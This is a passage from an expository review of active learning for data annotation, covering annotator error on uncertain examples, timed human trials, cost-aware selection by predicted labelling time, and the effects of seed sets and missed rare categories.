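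Baldridge and Palmer attribute the drop to uncertain clauses taking longer to label or being easier to get wrong, especially for someone who trusts the model's suggestions. But their accuracy figures do not show that the annotator made more mistakes when he saw suggestions. On uncertain clauses, 60.3% of his labels matched the original corpus with suggestions and 60.0% without. He may have spent extra time weighing suggestions that were often wrong. His mistakes may also have been different. If an annotator accepts a wrong suggestion, the model is trained on its own mistake. A mistake the annotator makes independently is less likely to match one the model already makes.

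The comparison between the two annotators depends on whether effort is measured in morphemes or in time. Per morpheme, the non-expert with random clauses and suggestions appeared to do better than the expert with uncertainty sampling. But the non-expert averaged 8.0 seconds per morpheme and the expert 4.1, and per hour the expert's best condition was clearly ahead of the non-expert's.

### People make more mistakes on the chosen examples

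Slower work is only part of the cost, because people also labelled the uncertain clauses less accurately. These are the shares of labels that matched the original corpus when the program made no suggestions:

| | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random clauses | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| Uncertain clauses | 61.2% | 60.0% |

With suggestions, the expert fell from 68.3% to 59.8% and the non-expert from 73.0% to 60.3%.

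Part of the expert's error in the table is disagreement with an older analysis of the language, so her lower score on random clauses does not mean that she knew less. Her own analysis had changed since linguists first labelled the corpus. She also used a new label for Spanish loanwords on nearly 9% of her morphemes, and the scoring counted every one of these as an error.

The two linguists also agreed with each other less on uncertain clauses, and this measure does not depend on the corpus. Without suggestions, they gave the same label to 83.9% of morphemes in the random clauses both had seen and 62.3% in the uncertain ones, although the first figure comes from only 39 clauses. Each was also less consistent with their own earlier labels on uncertain clauses. The non-expert repeated his label 90.1% of the time on clauses shared by his unaided text-order and unaided random conditions, but only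 77.7% of the time on clauses shared by his two uncertainty conditions.

Annotators were more likely to mislabel uncertain clauses than random ones, but the models still improved faster with the uncertain clauses in three of the four comparisons.

Recent crowd work shows the same fall in accuracy. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, hired workers on the platform Upwork to sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections into categories. Nine or ten people labelled every text. The researchers then ran simulations in which each query returned the label that a particular worker had given. For texts chosen by entropy and sent to a random worker, the share of correct answers was lower than for random texts in all three collections:

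| Correct answers | Random texts | Texts chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

Entropy selection did poorly on the news stories, and no selection method was consistently best across the three collections. On film plots, the best method had several workers label each text. It covered only about four texts a round instead of about 20, but roughly three of the four labels were correct. Asking more workers does not help when they all make the same choice. For 89 of the 3,000 news stories, no worker chose the official category. One of these stories reported that currency traders had become gloomier about the dollar. Nine workers filed it under business, an understandable choice, and one under sport, but the official category was world news.

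The nurses' accuracy, by contrast, did not fall. Measured against the corpus, nurse 1's F-measure was 0.82 with random sentences and 0.83 with CAUSE, and nurse 2's was 0.81 and 0.82. The difference may come from how each rule measures uncertainty. CAUSE favours long sentences because it adds up the model's uncertainty over all the words, so a sentence can rank highly even if each word is easy. Baldridge and Palmer averaged the entropy over the morphemes in a clause, so a clause ranked highly only if the model was uncertain about its morphemes on average, and text that a model is uncertain about is often hard for people too. Correcting for length may therefore replace long sentences with difficult ones, and a project that does it should expect more labelling errors.

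A project that tests its annotators on random examples and then gives them uncertain ones will therefore overestimate the quality of their labels. The same would apply if people qualified on an AI system's typical outputs and then reviewed its most doubtful ones.

### Timed trials since 2020

Few timed trials since 2020 have compared active learning with random sampling. Margatina and Aletras (2023) explain in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* that a fair comparison is too laborious and expensive for academic research, because it would mean repeating the whole loop with real annotators for every selection method on the same data. Researchers therefore tend to include one human factor at a time. Totakura and colleagues used real mistakes but no labelling times. Herde and colleagues had recorded labelling times for their animal photographs but trained their simulated models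 on the true labels, even though people had identified only about 67% of the animals correctly.

Two live studies from 2022 compared active with random selection, and the results of both favoured active learning. Neither study involved labelling text or used ordinary uncertainty sampling.

*Efficient Human-in-the-loop System for Guiding DNNs Attention* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied image classifiers that had learned the wrong cues, such as recognising boats by the water around them. Sixteen students looked at heat maps of the regions the classifier relied on and marked the regions it should use instead, either by clicking or by drawing outlines. Each student spent 45 minutes in each of four conditions, in an order that varied between students.

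| | Accuracy after 45 minutes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, random images | 82.2% | 6.7 |
| Clicks, chosen images | 84.3% | 5.3 |
| Outlines, random images | 82.0% | 8.7 |
| Outlines, chosen images | 83.1% | 7.3 |

The chosen images were faster to mark as well as more useful. With clicks, a chosen image would have matched a random one for the time spent even if it had taught the classifier only about 80% as much. The selection rule caused this reversal by picking the images whose heat maps were most typical of the collection. Students therefore saw the same kind of mistake repeatedly and could correct it quickly. Such a rule makes sense for correcting a widespread fault but would be a poor way to find rare ones. In a separate test with a four-hour limit and no recruited participants, He and colleagues also used entropy to choose uncertain images. This beat random selection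 by one percentage point on boats and 0.2 points on aeroplanes, so uncertain images were also slightly more useful for the time spent.

The other study, *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (Löffler, Zanca and colleagues, 2022), asked for comparisons instead of labels. It showed 18 people five-second scenes from a football match. For each question, participants saw one scene and eight others and picked the most similar of the eight, or skipped the question. The best selection rule favored questions whose answers the model could not predict but which a person was likely to answer consistently. It subtracted the uncertainty that would remain even if the model were right about how similar the scenes are, so it avoided questions that were simply ambiguous.

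This rule produced the most accurate models of each person's judgement, and people answered its questions about as quickly as random ones, in 9.5 seconds on average against 9.7. But the program needed another 6.1 seconds to choose each question, and several participants found the wait tough. Including the wait, a chosen question took about 60% longer than a random one, so a participant could have answered 32 random questions in the time needed for 20 chosen ones. Faster computers or background processing, as in the nurses' trial, could remove much of this delay.

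Löffler and colleagues always ran the active phase last, so practice or fatigue may have affected its results. When participants saw the same questions again later, they gave the same response only about half the time. Active learning helped more when participants were more consistent, and training on answers from the least consistent third often did not improve the model.

Another timed study, *Adapting Coreference Resolution Models through Active Learning* (2021), asked participants to match a highlighted phrase, such as a pronoun, to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. In 45 minutes, one participant labelled about 100 phrases when they came from a few documents, but only about 30 when they came from many, because each new document had to be read. For this participant, a rule that selected phrases from many documents would have been worth the time only if each phrase improved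 the model more than three times as much.

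## Can a system learn which questions are worth a person's time?

In some tasks, a system can learn which questions are worth a person's time, but this does not always save time. In cost-aware selection, a program predicts how long each example will take to label and chooses those expected to bring the most improvement per second. In a 2019 trial with people labelling hospital notes, this reduced labelling time by 20.5% to 30.2% compared with random sampling. In an older experiment with email signatures, it did worse than random sampling even though the program was given the exact time each signature had taken to label.

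The usual score is a ratio:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{u(x)}{\hat{t}(x)}$$

Here $u(x)$ is the model's uncertainty about example $x$, which stands in for the benefit of labelling it, and $\hat{t}(x)$ is the predicted labelling time. Suppose a long note has an uncertainty of 2.0 units and should take 60 seconds to label, while a short note has 0.9 units and should take 15. Ordinary uncertainty sampling would pick the long note, but the short one has the higher ratio of uncertainty to time, at 0.060 units per second against 0.033.

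If the short note really takes 40 seconds, it yields only 0.023 units per second, and the long note was the better choice. The two are equal if the short note takes 27 seconds. Over an hour, 60 long notes would be worth 120 units. Short notes would be worth 216 units at 15 seconds each but only 81 at 40 seconds.

Such errors do not cancel out, because the program picks the examples with the highest scores. Examples with underestimated times move up the ranking, while those with overestimated times move down and stay in the pool. The chosen examples will therefore tend to take longer than predicted.

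Picking the best ratio each time can also waste part of a fixed budget. If an annotator has 60 seconds left and only these two notes remain, the rule picks the short one and leaves too little time for the long one, which was worth more than twice as much. With thousands of short examples this loss is tiny, but it can matter when each example takes hours. Sporring points to a 2015 study by Haertel and colleagues on when this rule works well over a whole budget.

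### Four tasks with recorded times

Settles, Craven and Friedland's *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (2008) tested selection that accounts for annotation time, using times recorded from people doing four tasks: extracting entities and relations from news stories, labelling images for retrieval, telling speculative sentences from definite ones, and extracting information from email signatures.

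Labelling time varied across examples and annotators, and people got faster early on. Interruptions added noise to the timings, since a pause with the clock running makes an easy example look slow.

The researchers then trained a program to predict labelling time from simple features, such as the length of a text and the number of entities in it. On three of the four tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual times ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. The program learned from the same annotator whose times it predicted, so a new annotator would first have to label some examples while being timed.

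Arora, Nyberg and Rosé (2009), in *Estimating Annotation Cost for Active Learning in a Multi-Annotator Environment*, point out that a correlation of 0.59 explains only about 34% of the variation in time. They conclude that such a predictor would get the ranking wrong in most cases, which is too harsh. If predicted and actual times follow a joint bell curve with correlation $r$, the chance of putting two random examples in the right order is

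$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives about 70% for a correlation of 0.59 and 82% for 0.85. These figures are rough because real labelling times are more skewed than a bell curve. They suggest the predictions were useful but often wrong.

Settles, Craven and Friedland then simulated active learning and measured its cost in recorded time. On the news stories, selection beat random sampling when it used the recorded times but not when it used predicted times, so better predictions might have saved time there. On the email signatures, selection did worse than random sampling even with the recorded times, which bad predictions cannot explain.

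### Studies that found savings

The 77% saving that Haertel and colleagues found in part-of-speech tagging is the largest in this group, but it comes from a formula for labelling time. For a sentence with $l$ words, of which $c$ need a corrected tag, the time in seconds is

$$t = 3.795\,l + 5.387\,c + 12.57$$

A 20-word sentence with two wrong tags takes an annotator about 99 seconds: 76 for its length, 11 for the corrections and a fixed 13. Length accounts for most of that time, so Haertel and colleagues divided each sentence's uncertainty by its number of words. With least confidence as the measure of uncertainty, this gave the 77% saving.

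They justified this by estimating the number of corrections as the sentence length multiplied by the model's accuracy. They should have multiplied by its error rate, but the conclusion still holds because the accuracy and the error rate are both the same for every sentence in a round.

The formula explains only 18% of the variation in the times used to fit it. Its totals could still be reasonable, because errors on individual sentences partly average out, unless the selected sentences are systematically harder than the formula assumes. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, one nurse took 27% longer per word on selected sentences. Adding 27% to the selected hours here would reduce the saving from 77% to 71%. The saving would disappear only if the selected sentences took more than four times as long as the formula predicts.

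Tomanek and Hahn used recorded times instead of a formula. They reran active learning on their news reports of plane crashes, this time letting the selection rule use the number of seconds that each sentence had taken. They compared the costs of reaching an F-measure of 0.85:

| Method | Seconds | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Over 6,060 | |
| Cost-aware selection, whole sentence labelled | 3,410 | 44% |
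| Cost-aware selection, only uncertain words labelled | 2,806 | 54% |

In the last row, the model filled in the labels it was confident about and left only the uncertain words to the annotator. Part of the 54% therefore comes from giving people less of each sentence to label. Both savings also depend on knowing in advance exactly how long each labelling task will take, which is impossible in a real project. Tomanek and Hahn planned to repeat the experiment with predicted times.

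*Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested the use of predicted labelling times with human annotators. Its method, Cost-CAUSE, combines the CAUSE rule from the nurses' trial with a model that predicts labelling time from a sentence's words and grammar. In simulations, Cost-CAUSE raised the area under the learning curve by up to 5.6% compared with random sampling and up to 4.9% compared with other active learning methods. In the live trial, it took 20.5% to 30.2% less time than random sampling.

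An earlier version also saved less time with real users than in simulation. *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*, the 2015 dissertation, reports that in simulation it cut the estimated time to reach an F-measure of 0.70 by about 33.3%. With real users, the most any one person saved was about 26.5%. Wei and colleagues say that annotators' accuracy, tiredness, and physical and mental condition noticeably affected their results.

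The studies differ in what the program knew about labelling times and in how the researchers measured the cost:

| Study and task | Times used for selection | Times used to measure cost | Compared with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles, Craven and Friedland, news relations | Predicted | Recorded | No better |
| Settles, Craven and Friedland, news relations | Recorded | Recorded | Better |
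| Settles, Craven and Friedland, email signatures | Recorded | Recorded | Worse |
| Haertel and colleagues, parts of speech | Sentence length as a stand-in | Formula | 77% less time |
| Tomanek and Hahn, names in news | Recorded | Recorded | 44% to 54% less time |
| Wei and colleagues, hospital notes | Predicted | Measured live | 20.5% to 30.2% less time |

Wei and colleagues' result is the best guide to what a project could expect, because their program had to predict annotation times and people then did the annotation. Their saving is also the smallest of those reported.

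### Uncertainty is a poor measure of benefit

One possible reason for the failure on email signatures is the uncertainty measure in the numerator of the ratio. Tomanek and Hahn first divided least confidence by labelling time, which did worse than random sampling even though they used the recorded times. They suggest that the same mistake may explain why cost-aware selection often did badly for Settles, Craven and Friedland, who also used the model's confidence in a whole sequence of labels.

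Least confidence can rank examples, but it doesn't measure how much more useful one is than another. The score cannot exceed 1, so no sentence can score twice as high as one at 0.6. Labelling times have no such limit, and one sentence can easily take five times as long as another. Dividing the score by labelling time therefore favours quick sentences, almost regardless of what the model could learn from them.

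Tomanek and Hahn corrected this by replacing the least confidence score $u$ with $e^{20u}$, which widens differences near the top of the scale. Suppose one sentence has a score of 0.95 and takes 10 seconds to annotate, while another has a score of 0.80 and takes 5.

| | Least confidence | Seconds | $u/t$ | $e^{20u}/t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sentence | 0.95 | 10 | 0.095 | 17.8 million |
| Quick sentence | 0.80 | 5 | 0.160 | 1.8 million |

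The quick sentence scores higher on the plain ratio, but after the correction the slow one scores ten times higher than the quick one. With the corrected ratio, selection that accounts for annotation time beat ordinary uncertainty sampling early in the learning curve.

The support for this correction is weak, though. Tomanek and Hahn assumed that another score, which adds up the model's uncertainty word by word, was a good approximation of how much each sentence improved the model, but they did not measure the improvement itself. The stretched score had a correlation of 0.90 with that sum, compared with 0.65 for plain least confidence. They also found the number 20 by experimenting on the same corpus, and another task might need a different one.

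They also tried ranking each sentence by uncertainty and by speed, then taking a weighted average of the two ranks, which avoids the question of units. With least confidence as the uncertainty measure, this worked best of the methods they compared when uncertainty had 75% of the weight. With equal weights, performance fell to the level of random sampling. A project would have to choose the weight before it had the data to test that choice.

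### People are slow on different examples

A time model trained on one annotator may not work for another. Arora and colleagues had 20 students and instructors label film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the passages that supported their labels. They split the participants into five groups of four, and everyone in a group labelled the same 25 reviews. A review took 165 seconds on average.

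The correlation between the times two people took on the same reviews averaged only 0.39. If the times follow a bell curve, this means that when one person took longer on review A than on review B, another person would too about 63% of the time. The average correlation ranged from 0.13 in one group to 0.54 in another.

These correlations matter more for selection than average speed does. If one annotator takes twice as long as another on every example, all the ratios halve and the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if the annotators are slow on different examples. Average speed matters for deciding who should label what, especially if the slower annotator charges the same hourly rate.

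Arora and colleagues tried to predict the times of people whose data they had not used for training:

| Information used | Correlation with actual time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Review length | 0.36 | 105 seconds |
| Length and the annotator's English background | 0.40 | 110 seconds |
| Length, background and number of highlighted passages | 0.63 | 88 seconds |

The number of passages an annotator highlights is the best predictor of annotation time, but it is of little use for selection because it is known only after the work is done. Without it, the predictions explained at most 16% of the variation in time. The researchers also scored annotators' English background from 1 to 3. Annotators with the top score were the fastest on average in every group that included them, but there was no reliable difference between the two lower scores.

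The two linguistics students who annotated Tomanek and Hahn's plane-crash corpus were much more alike. They took similar average times on each block of 100 sentences, and the same blocks tended to be hard or easy for both. They had similar training, and an average sentence took them only about five seconds. When they labelled noun phrases, one student got faster over the first nine blocks, about 4,500 phrases, and then worked at roughly the same pace as the other.

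A time model may therefore carry over between similarly trained people doing quick, well-defined work, but not between people who read and judge long texts differently. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) treats cost as depending on both the example and the annotator. Reviewing an AI agent's work is probably closer to judging film reviews than to marking names. One reviewer may know the programming language and another the business rules, so different records would slow each of them down.

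### When there is little to gain

Cost-aware selection can save time only if some informative examples are also quick to label. The nurses in Chen and colleagues' trial marked about the same number of entities per minute whichever sentences they labelled. If every entity also taught the model the same amount, every sentence would have the same ratio of information to labelling time, and the program's choice would not matter. This may also help explain the poor result on email signatures, if their labelling time depended mainly on how much information they contained.

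A small pool limits the saving too. In Tomanek and Hahn's experiment, the advantage over ordinary active learning disappeared after about 4,000 seconds of labelling with least confidence and about 2,500 with margin, because the pool held only about 2,800 sentences and the program was running out of ones that were both quick and useful. The shortage was especially clear when they capped the labelling time per sentence. When they excluded every sentence that took more than 7.5 seconds, the F-measure never rose above 0.84. A 15-second cap allowed it to reach 0.88, but the results were no different from those without a cap. Tomanek and Hahn expect larger savings from larger pools, though they did not test this.

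The saving also depends on the target accuracy. In Haertel and colleagues' simulation, random sampling took the fewest hours at low target accuracies, and uncertainty sampling with entropy saved hours only from about 91%.

Wei and colleagues' live trial did not include active learning without a time model, so a saving over random sampling does not show how much the time model contributed. The time model is a plausible reason for the improvement, because the original CAUSE rule had roughly tied with random sampling in the nurses' trial, but that comparison is between separate trials.

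### Studies from 2026

*Beyond uncertainty in modern active learning for trustworthy AI*, a 2026 review, finds that most active learning research still treats annotation effort in a simplified way. It recommends checking predicted effort against measured time, clicks, corrections, fatigue and disagreement. Recent studies vary widely in how much of this they do.

In *CAL-Log*, Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya (2026) divide entropy by a predicted time that grows with the logarithm of a text's length. They argue that people skim, so a 500-word text takes only about 1.6 times as long as a 50-word one. CAL-Log also updates its time model for each annotator, using the last five labels. In simulations on six text collections, CAL-Log took an average of 38 minutes to reach an F-measure of 0.80, compared with 94 minutes for random sampling and 149 for entropy alone.

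Those minutes are simulated, and the simulation is inconsistent with the argument about skimming. It assumes three seconds per text plus 0.24 seconds per word, before adding noise and fatigue. A 500-word text then takes 123 seconds and a 50-word text 15, a ratio of more than eight. This makes avoiding long texts look much more valuable than it would be if people skimmed. A simpler version of the rule, which assumed time was proportional to length, needed only 32 minutes. In a trial with 42 people, 30 said the system had correctly identified their reading style, at least partly. The trial did not measure whether the system saved them time.

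Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured how long people took and used the results to choose the type of question. The task was to learn which words have positive or negative associations. Besides labelling single words, people could pick the most positive word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words ended. The researchers timed 83 people on picking and 63 on ranking, with many people doing both. They fitted these formulas, where $n$ is the number of words in the list:

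$$t_{\text{pick}} = 4.01 + 0.63\,n, \qquad t_{\text{rank}} = -0.32 + 4.41\,n$$

They then simulated the answers from existing crowd ratings of the words. Multiplying the number of questions by the time for each gives the total for a list of four words:

| Type of question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per question | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
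| Pick and label one of four | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer questions than labelling, but took only 42% less time. Picking one word was slightly faster overall, even though it needed more than twice as many questions as ranking. When the researchers considered longer lists, they calculated that ranking ten words gained the most information per second. Their method, which takes answering time into account, reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning that used labels alone. But the time formulas depend only on the type of question and the length of the list, so people will probably take longer than predicted if the program selects words that are hard to compare.

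Long, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Machine Co-Boosted Bug Report Identification with Mutualistic Neural Active Learning*, timed people as they decided whether each selected report to a software project described a bug. Their program selected reports by giving equal weight to the model's uncertainty, how readable a report was, and how easily a person could identify its type, without predicting how long the report would take to label.

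Ten participants each labelled 30 reports chosen this way and 30 chosen at random, in shuffled order. The 300 chosen reports took 40 minutes in total, and the 300 random ones took 128 minutes. Every participant was faster on the chosen reports. An expert checked 60 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them, so the speed did not seem to come from careless work.

This is a 69% saving in time for the same number of labels, not for the same model performance. The chosen reports would do at least as well as random ones for the time spent if each improved the model at least 31% as much as a random one, and they may well have done so. In a simulation, Long and colleagues replaced their rule with one that favoured variety over ease of labelling. The F-measure rose by only 1.14%, and the reports became much harder to read.

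They nevertheless found that the reports people liked were not always the best for training. A clear report that followed a standard template was easy to classify but contained little that was new to the model, while a report that was mostly a long error log was hard to read but full of technical patterns. Similarly, a rule that favoured quick cases could keep reviewers of AI agents away from long, confusing records, even when those records contained the failures they most needed to find.

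## How much do the first labelled examples matter?

The first labelled examples matter a lot when a project can collect only a few labels or has to learn a rare category. Otherwise their influence usually fades as people label more. Most projects pick the seed set at random because there is no trained model yet to guide the choice. *Op-Fed* (2025), a dataset of labelled sentences from US central bank meetings, began with a uniform random sample.

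The seed set sets where a learning curve starts. In MITRE's timed experiment, 15 labelled documents gave the tagger an F-measure of 0.47. The seed also influences which examples the model first chooses for people to label. The early lead from a good seed may last or disappear.

A better seed set can raise the starting point of a learning curve, and it can also improve the examples that active learning chooses next. These effects are hard to tell apart on a single curve. To separate them, an experimenter can continue from the same seed set with active learning in one run and random sampling in another. A better seed set has only raised the starting point if it helps both runs equally, but has also improved the choices if it helps active learning more. Chandra, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning*, added random runs for this purpose and likened them to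 a placebo group.

### Why a weak model chooses badly

Uncertainty sampling picks examples near the model's boundary between categories. After ten or twenty labels, that boundary may be in the wrong place. Suppose a spam filter has been trained on only three spam emails, all offering loans. It will give genuine emails from banks a spam probability near 50%, but may give a fake parcel notice a probability near zero. Uncertainty sampling then selects more emails about loans for people to label, and the filter learns nothing about parcel scams.

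A weak model may also give nearly the same probability to every example, with differences that are mostly noise. Picking the most uncertain examples is then close to picking at random, and the two learning curves coincide. This may be why least confidence and random sampling performed equally well for the first several thousand tokens in MITRE's simulations. If the model is confidently wrong, active learning can do worse than random sampling at first and overtake it later.

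Researchers call this the cold-start problem. A common explanation is that neural networks fit a handful of examples too closely and then give unreliable probabilities. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, tested that explanation in a simulation. They trained one network on every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and used its margins to choose examples for a new network. The new network started with ten labels and received ten more per round.

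Choosing the most uncertain photographs worked badly even with this much better measure of uncertainty. Averaged over 100 networks, it did worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. Hacohen and colleagues suggest that the ordinary method does less harm because its estimates are so unreliable that it behaves more like random sampling. Bad estimates are therefore only part of the problem, since a model with few labels also seems to learn very little from borderline examples.

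### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

Hacohen and colleagues explain this with a toy model in which 80% of the examples are in an easy region and 20% in a hard one. A label in the hard region has only a tenth of the effect on the error there. If the first $m$ labels are spread at random, the total error is

$$E(m) = 0.8\,e^{-0.8m} + 0.2\,e^{-0.02m}$$

One more label reduces the error at a rate of $0.8\,e^{-0.8m}$ in the easy region and $0.02\,e^{-0.02m}$ in the hard one. At the start, an easy example reduces the error 40 times as much as a hard one. The two are equal when $m$ is about 4.7, and by $m = 10$ the hard example reduces it about 60 times as much. These numbers are arbitrary, and the switch comes much later in real tasks. Hacohen and colleagues prove that a switch from easy to hard examples occurs under certain conditions on how the error falls, and show that a pair of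 linear classifiers can meet them.

Their selection method for small budgets, TypiClust, looks for typical examples and needs no labels to start:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool, so that similar photographs get similar numerical descriptions.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels after the next batch.
3. Take the largest clusters that contain no labelled example, and pick the most typical photograph from each. A photograph is typical if its 20 nearest neighbours are close to it.

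With ten labels chosen this way, a classifier that also learned from the unlabelled photographs reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Hacohen and colleagues report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection. TypiClust's choices covered the categories much more evenly, which explains part of the improvement. Ten random photographs from ten equally common categories include only about 6.5 of the categories on average, and a classifier will rarely recognise a category for which it has no label. TypiClust also beat random seeds that the researchers had balanced by category, so even coverage was not its only advantage.

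TypiClust's accuracy depended on both clustering the photographs and picking typical ones. Accuracy fell when the researchers picked a random or untypical photograph from each cluster, and also when they picked typical photographs without clustering, which produced near-duplicates. In another test, TypiClust and its competitors started from the same randomly chosen labelled examples. TypiClust still did best, so its later choices were also better. Its accuracy rose further when it chose the first examples too.

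Uncertainty sampling does worse than TypiClust with small budgets but better with large ones, so a project would need to know when to switch. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) offers SelectAL, a procedure for choosing the strategy at each budget. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) tried to reproduce it in *Uncertainty Herding* and got inconsistent and unreliable decisions.

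Bae and colleagues propose a single rule that changes gradually. It scores a set $S$ of labelled examples by how well they cover the uncertain parts of a pool of $N$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{s \in S} k(x_n, s)$$

Here $U(x_n)$ is the model's uncertainty about example $x_n$, and $k(x_n, s)$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between $x_n$ and a labelled example $s$. The rule, called UHerding, repeatedly picks the example that would raise this score the most.

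Two adjustments make the rule work at any budget. First, the program corrects the model's probabilities to match how often the model is right. A poor model is then almost equally uncertain about every example, so the rule picks examples that represent the pool. Second, the program narrows its definition of "similar" as the labelled examples get closer together. Each label then covers only its immediate surroundings, and the rule becomes more like uncertainty sampling.

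The table shows the average percentage-point gain or loss in accuracy relative to random selection in their CIFAR-10 simulations. MaxHerding is the same rule without the uncertainty term.

| Selection rule | Small budgets | Medium budgets | Large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | +4.9 | −0.8 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +6.2 | +0.1 |
| UHerding | +5.5 | +7.8 | +3.0 |

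These experiments used photographs and counted labels rather than time, but a timed trial with text also favoured representative examples early on. In *Visual Supervision in Bootstrapped Information Extraction*, Berger, Nagesh and colleagues (2018) asked ten people to sort names into four categories, such as people and organisations. Everyone started from the same ten seed names per category. They used two displays, with ten rounds of up to a minute on each. One display listed the names the model was least certain about. The other showed a varied, representative selection as points on a map, with similar names close together.

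The map led to slightly better models, with an average recall of 88.8% against 87.2% for the list. People also labelled far more names with the map, 788 on average against 217, though a little less accurately. They could mark a whole group of neighbouring points at once, so the display may explain much or all of the gain. The display and the choice of names are partly linked, because the most uncertain names did not form groups that people could label together.

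### When the seed misses a category

If a category makes up a share $q$ of the pool, the chance that $n$ random examples include none of it is $(1-q)^n$.

| Examples in the seed set | Category is 5% of the pool | 2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 46% | 74% | 93% |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 78% |
| 150 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 47% |

A random seed needs roughly $3/q$ examples to keep the risk of missing a category at about 5%, where $q$ is the category's share of the pool. That is 150 examples for a category that makes up 2% of the pool and 3,000 for one that makes up 0.1%. The formula assumes independent draws. Fifteen consecutive sentences from one document are more likely to miss a category than fifteen from different documents.

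If the seed examples leave out a category, uncertainty sampling may keep missing it. Suppose 2% of the sentences in a set of hospital notes mention an allergy, but none of the seed sentences do. The first model might label the allergy sentences as ordinary text with 97% confidence. These sentences would then rank near the bottom of the list for labelling, so nobody would correct the mistake and the next model would repeat it. Random sampling avoids this problem, since another 100 random sentences would include at least one allergy mention 87% of the time.

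Researchers call this the missed-class effect, or the missed-cluster effect when the overlooked group is only part of a category. Overall accuracy barely reveals it, because a classifier that gets every example wrong in a category that makes up 2% of the data can still be 98% accurate.

Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, simulated the effect with seed sets of 20 sentences. They made ten random sets, ten containing only the more common type of entity, ten rich in the rarer type, and ten containing no entities.

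The researchers first used an artificial corpus that combined news with biomedical text. The tagger had to find cancers, which were common, and people, who appeared in about 7% of sentences. No sentence contained both. In one run that started from a seed without entities, active learning went through almost 30,000 tokens (about 1,200 sentences at the corpus's average length) before the tagger began to learn people's names. If the researchers had stopped earlier, the tagger would have been reasonably good at finding cancers and useless at finding people. It recovered only because it occasionally mistook a person's name for a possible cancer and selected it for labelling.

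On average over ten runs, active learning beat random sampling at learning people's names only when it started from seeds rich in those names. It did worse even when it started from random seeds, which is less surprising given that 20 random sentences from this corpus have a 23% chance of containing no people's names.

The problem was much smaller in ordinary text, where different types of entity appear together. In a biomedical corpus, 26% of the sentences with the more common type also contained the rarer one, and in a news corpus 31% did. An annotator who labels a sentence because the tagger is unsure about one type also labels any entities of the other type in it, which Tomanek and colleagues call co-selection. In the biomedical corpus, a tagger that had seen only the common type soon learned both when active learning selected whole sentences, but the rarer type again lagged behind when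 it selected single words. Selecting whole sentences therefore offers some protection against a bad seed, although they take longer to label than single words.

Active learning does not always miss a category in other tasks either. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) tested whether entropy selection distorts the mix of categories in text classification, and found no evidence of this in the examples collected overall.

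### Finding rare examples before training

Dligach and Palmer (2011), in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, looked for a way to get rare categories into the seed without labelling anything first. They studied 25 English verbs, each with one common meaning and one that accounted for at most 20% of its uses. They used a language model trained on general text to estimate how probable each sentence was, then took the least probable 10% as the seed, because unusual meanings tend to come with unusual wording. With an average of 232 examples per verb, that was about 21 sentences. Over all sample sizes, this method found 11% more of the rare uses than random sampling.

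In one simulation, a model trained on the whole pool reached 94.4% accuracy. Active learning from a random seed matched this after about 5% of the pool was labelled. It learned faster when the seed was made up of improbable sentences, and reached 95.0% accuracy with about 15% of the pool labelled. The gain over the random seed is small but statistically significant across the whole learning curve.

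But the classifier was still poor at recognising the rare meanings. When it started from the improbable sentences, it recognised about 13% of the rare uses at its best, and only 7% once it had all the labels. Dligach and Palmer attribute the drop to the growing number of common examples, which outweighed the rare ones. A good seed can introduce a rare category, but the model may need many more examples to learn it.

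One way to get them is to search for likely members of the category instead of uncertain examples. *Accelerating the annotation of sparse named entities by dynamic sentence selection* (Tsuruoka, Tsujii and Ananiadou, 2008) simulated this with names of RNA molecules, which appeared in 4.4% of 18,546 biomedical sentences. For each sentence, the program added up the probabilities that an RNA name begins at each word. People would then label the 100 sentences with the highest totals, and the program would retrain the tagger.

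When the labelled sentences contained only 0.4% of the RNA names in the corpus, 85 of the next 100 sentences the program picked contained an RNA name. After 2,500 sentences, or 13.5% of the corpus, it had found 99.2% of the names. The method needs a few examples to start from, and it is meant to find nearly every member of a category, not to train the best model with the fewest labels.

### How long the difference lasts

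An early lead disappears once people have labelled the whole pool, but few projects get that far, so it matters how quickly the lead shrinks.

Chandra and colleagues used four image collections to test whether chosen seeds work better than random ones. Reviewers approved their plan before the experiments began, which made it harder to report only favourable comparisons. Some seeds contained the images that a network trained without labels did worst on, and others drew evenly from clusters of images. The team combined the seeds with a range of selection rules and planned five runs of each combination. The chosen seeds were not conclusively better than random ones in the long run, although one method of picking hard images looked promising.

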